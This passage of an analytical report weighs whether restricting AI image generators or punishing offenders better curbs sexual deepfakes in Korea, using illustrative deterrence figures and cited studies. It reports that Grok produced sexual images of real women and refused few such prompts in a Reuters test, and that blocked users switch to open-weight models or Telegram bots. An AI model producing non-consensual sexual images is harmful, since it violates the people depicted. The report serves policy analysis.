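The formula treats each offence as one attempt, but users can try again. If a filter blocks 90 percent of attempts and a user makes five independent ones, it has a 59 percent chance of blocking all five. Safeguards would then prevent about 18 percent of offences instead of 27 percent.

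The 51 percent figure is also based on the assumption that fear of punishment and refusals work independently. They may instead stop different people, with punishment deterring those who plan ahead and refusals stopping those who act on impulse. If the two groups did not overlap at all, only 43 percent of offences would remain. If refusals stopped only people whom punishment would have deterred anyway, 70 percent would remain, and the safeguards would have prevented no additional offences.

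An average of 27 percent can also hide large differences between offenders. Take 100 imaginary makers, with all the numbers again illustrative:

| Maker | Number | Share stopped | Makers stopped | Fakes each | Fakes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive pupils | 50 | 50% | 25 | 3 | 75 |
| Bot customers | 40 | 5% | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Sellers | 10 | 0% | 0 | 300 | 0 |

Restrictions stop 27 of the 100 makers but prevent only 95 of the 3,550 fakes, less than 3 percent. A school would see a large improvement, while the media standards commission might not notice any change. Counting fakes understates the benefit of restrictions because 25 pupils may target 25 different victims, whereas a seller may make hundreds of fakes of the same few singers.

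### What is known about the values

The Korean record gives weak evidence on deterrence. Monthly police bookings fell by about half from the 2024–25 crackdown to 2026, but the commission was receiving more fakes than ever, according to figures in The Korea Herald. Estimates of deterrence could therefore range from zero, based only on the commission's figures, to as high as 50 percent, based only on the police figures.

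Evidence on how often generators block sexual requests comes from tests of particular products, and the results vary enormously. OpenAI's service let through about half a percent of sexual prompts in the company's own test, while Grok refused only 10 of the 55 that Reuters reporters gave it in January 2026. A filter also has to cover every route to the same model. The Verge found, according to TechSpot, that people in Britain could still use X's and Grok's apps and websites to undress women in photographs, although X had said it was blocking such requests there.

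The Korean record contains almost no information on which generators offenders used. *From Celebrities to Anyone* attributes 42.4 percent of the fully generated images on a 4chan board to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3 percent to Flux, and 66.5 percent of the videos to Wan. All three are open-weight. If Korean offenders used the same mix, filters run by mainstream providers would reach less than half of the offences.

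Korean pupils may well use a different mix of tools. The researchers could not reliably trace pictures where only the clothing had changed, which is probably what a pupil with a classmate's photograph would make. The board also connects people who can't make fakes with people who can. On another 4chan board, Medeiros and colleagues found that Grok accounted for 12.9 percent of model mentions, slightly more than Stable Diffusion, so even experienced users are interested in mainstream tools.

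The value of p also depends on the restriction. Adding app stores, undressing sites and Telegram bots to the list would raise p, because many of them run open-weight models for their customers. But b would probably fall, since their operators try to evade restrictions that OpenAI enforces willingly.

Police could improve the estimate of p by asking suspects which tool they used. Estimating r would be harder, because researchers would have to know what people did after a refusal. A provider can see whether a blocked user tries again on its own service, but not whether he opens a Telegram bot.

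### Whether blocked users give up or switch

Studies of online communities mostly suggest that users move elsewhere when a community is shut down. In February 2018 Reddit banned a deepfake forum with more than 90,000 subscribers, and many of them moved to MrDeepfakes, according to Ding and colleagues. After MrDeepfakes closed in 2025, deepfake activity on the three sites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied rose above the level they had estimated.

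A 4chan board where people ask for sexual images had about 3,300 more posts a week than expected. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86 percent asked for a sexual deepfake, and people often described the women as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates. These requests are more like those in the Korean "acquaintance" rooms than those in a market for celebrity fakes.

Another site gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected, or roughly 2,560 over 23 weeks. Only 1,880 people had ever posted media on MrDeepfakes, according to the count Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro use. Even if some contributors were counted again after a long absence, the increase looks too large to come only from former MrDeepfakes posters. Former viewers may have started posting, or better generators may have attracted new people. The study therefore can't provide a value for r.

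The two researchers compare the episode with the 2018 American laws against sex trafficking. Two large sites for sex advertisements closed, but within months there were more advertisements than before and offshore sites had more visitors. People who earn a living through such advertisements have a stronger reason to find a new site than a pupil who wants to see what an app can do.

Evidence from Civitai's ban on models of real people is weaker. Medeiros and colleagues found a brief rise in mentions of models and other resources on 4chan in July and August 2025, two months after the ban, and suggest displacement as a possible cause. Their data start in June, so they can't compare the rise with activity before the ban.

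Anyone who already knows where to ask can quickly switch to another tool. In one Reddit thread, a user asked why a Telegram bot had stopped working. One person complained about losing unused credits, and another posted a link to an alternative.

All these studies observe people who stayed active somewhere. A boy who tried an app once, got a refusal and gave up leaves no post on 4chan, so the studies probably make switching look more common than it is among casual users.

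Research on ordinary crime gives more reason for optimism. In 1980 West German police began to fine motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet. Pat Mayhew, Ronald Clarke and David Elliott found that motorcycle thefts then fell by about two-thirds in six years, presumably because few people who stole on impulse had a helmet with them. Thefts of cars and bicycles did not rise enough to offset this. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder. They found that crime shifted to other places or forms in about a quarter of their observations, and that about as often it also fell in places or forms the measure had not targeted.

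Opening another website is much easier than finding another vehicle to steal, so r for image generators could be lower than those studies suggest. But the Grok episode shows that even small obstacles deter people. Fontana and colleagues describe four steps that used to be necessary: finding a tool, getting a photograph, making the fake in private and posting it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all four with a single public reply. Undressing sites had existed for years, yet @Grok soon produced sexual images far faster than the leading sites did. Presumably, many of the people who used @Grok to make these images had never bothered with such a site.

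Some of those users were joining a public joke, and many asked for bikinis rather than nudes, so we can't tell from the episode how many would have gone elsewhere for a nude of a classmate. But it suggests that some people who use an easy tool wouldn't use a harder one.

People who can't make a fake themselves may also struggle to get one from strangers. Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests for images on 4chan and could match only 62 (0.4 percent) with a reply that fulfilled them. The true share must be higher, because their software missed some replies and makers may post an image without replying to the request. Some requesters also learn to make fakes. Of 172 named users who posted their own images, 71 had first appeared in another role, and 40 of those had previously been in contact with someone who taught others.

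A reasonable guess is that r is high for pupils who come across an app and low for people who already belong to a forum or Telegram room. The illustrative value of 0.5 is between the two and may not describe either group well.

### The case for restricting generators

Some of the support in Korea for acting before an image exists comes from researchers. 윤 reports that in June 2026 the Korean Women's Development Institute, a state research body, called for safety standards that would let developers check AI for risks such as deepfake sex crimes during development. Heo Min-sook, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, described the problem with acting later at the August 2026 forum. While the authorities try to identify and punish offenders, she said, "victims' lives are already being devastated online". In The Korea Times' account, she was criticising the slowness of the law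 and did not call for limits on generators.

One argument for restricting generators is that so many offenders are young. Cho Seung-no of the Seoul police believes many of them don't realise that the offence is serious. If so, a refusal can stop them where a longer sentence would not, and it could include a warning that the request is criminal. Speakers at the forum wanted more education for the same reason. Lessons reach every pupil, including those who would use a tool without safeguards, whereas a refusal comes just as a pupil is about to commit the offence.

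Supporters of early restriction also argue that the harm is complete once an image exists. The Seoul court that awarded damages over undistributed videos accepted part of this argument. But each new viewer adds to the harm, so stopping the spread still helps, though removal is often slow. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which researchers reported sexual images on X as non-consensual and X removed none within three weeks, while copyright complaints about similar images worked quickly. American platforms now have 48 hours to act, which somewhat weakens the case for early restriction, but the deadline applies only after someone has found and reported the image.

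Foreign platforms don't answer many Korean police requests, which is another reason to act early. But most of the generators are foreign too, so restricting them avoids this problem only with large providers that want to do business in Korea. Korean regulators had little to threaten X with over Grok, and the operator of an undressing site may ignore them.

For that reason, some supporters want restrictions to go beyond the tools. Agora Digital Transformation, a German group, found that one in six women in the European Parliament had been the target of a sexual deepfake. According to 정 (2026), in *유럽의회 여성의원 다수 딥페이크 피해⋯EU, 관련 앱 금지*, the group argues that banning apps is not enough. It wants payment companies and domain registrars to share responsibility, and search engines to make the sites harder to find. Unlike safeguards at OpenAI or Google, these measures could reach a bot's customers.

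### The case for relying on punishment

Korean police are the main supporters of the view that punishment works, though the commission's figures cast doubt on the fall in crime that police reported in June 2026. Police have not said that generators should stay unrestricted. Cho called the tools "remarkably easy to access", but his proposals were about cooperation with foreign countries and platforms.

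Punishment has one clear advantage over safeguards. Article 14-2 covers a fake whether it came from a chatbot, a bot, a home computer or a photo editor, so an offender can't escape the law by switching tools. But he can expect to escape punishment if nobody finds the image. The Seoul police officer in Jung's report allegedly kept making fakes for more than two years while serving on the force, despite an earlier investigation for a similar offence. His case suggests that some offenders continue even when they have good reason to know the risk, though the law may still deter others, who would never appear in a police report.

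Sceptics of restriction are right that filters at companies like OpenAI do not stop bots, which ignore mainstream rules. Their objection is weaker against laws like Britain's, which make it a crime to supply an undressing bot, and against payment companies that stop serving one. Filters could still stop a pupil who would have used a mainstream app and never looked for a bot.

Developers sometimes place the responsibility on users. According to ForkLog, Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Grok generated images only when users asked and would refuse anything illegal, and he blamed unexpected results on hostile hacking. Users are responsible for what they request, but the Reuters reporters did not need to hack Grok, and competing systems refused the same prompts. By promising that Grok would refuse illegal requests, Musk also accepted that it should have limits.

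Concern about lawful users is easier to defend. In September 2026 the National Assembly Research Service warned that heavy regulation of online content could lead users to censor themselves and platforms to delete too much (서, 2026, *입법조사처 "7·7 정통망법, 표현의 자유 위축 우려…별도 온라인 안전법 필요*). Under amendments to the Network Act that took effect that July, people who post illegal or false information can face punitive damages and fines on top of existing penalties. The service proposed a separate online safety law under which platforms would assess risks and act first, the government would supervise them afterwards, and users could appeal.

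The warning was about posts, but an image generator's provider that fears a large fine could also refuse too many requests. Few people have a lawful need to undress a stranger in a photograph, so a narrow rule against that would burden few lawful users, while a rule against all revealing clothing would affect shops, swimmers and artists. The research service's proposal could also suit generators, since it would require companies to reduce foreseeable risks without having the state judge each picture.

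Korean lawmakers have continued to rely mainly on punishment. In August 2026 the National Assembly was considering a bill to criminalise AI-generated sexual content that shows fictional people, according to *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people* (Jung, 2026). If the bill passes, Korea will still have no specific offence for supplying tools that digitally undress real people.

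Women's groups don't fully agree with either side. The protesters of September 2024 wanted makers, distributors and viewers punished alike. Kim Yeo-jin, who heads the non-profit Korea Cyber Sexual Violence Response Center, told AFP in a report carried by The Straits Times that no amount of removing content would be enough without more gender equality in society and in schools. Her argument also applies to safeguards, since a boy who can't make a fake nude of a classmate can still humiliate her with an ordinary photograph and a lie. But a provider can change a filter in days, without waiting the years it takes to change attitudes.

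A more modest argument for punishment is that it should come first. Korea already has the offences, the undercover powers and detectives who know how to use them, whereas nobody has shown that a law on tools reduces the number of fakes. Korea could also make some of the most useful improvements, such as joining the Budapest Convention, without first settling what a generator may produce. But providers can improve their filters without taking detectives off other cases, so Korea can work on punishment and generator restrictions at the same time. Waiting is also risky with open-weight models, because a later law can't recall copies people have already downloaded.
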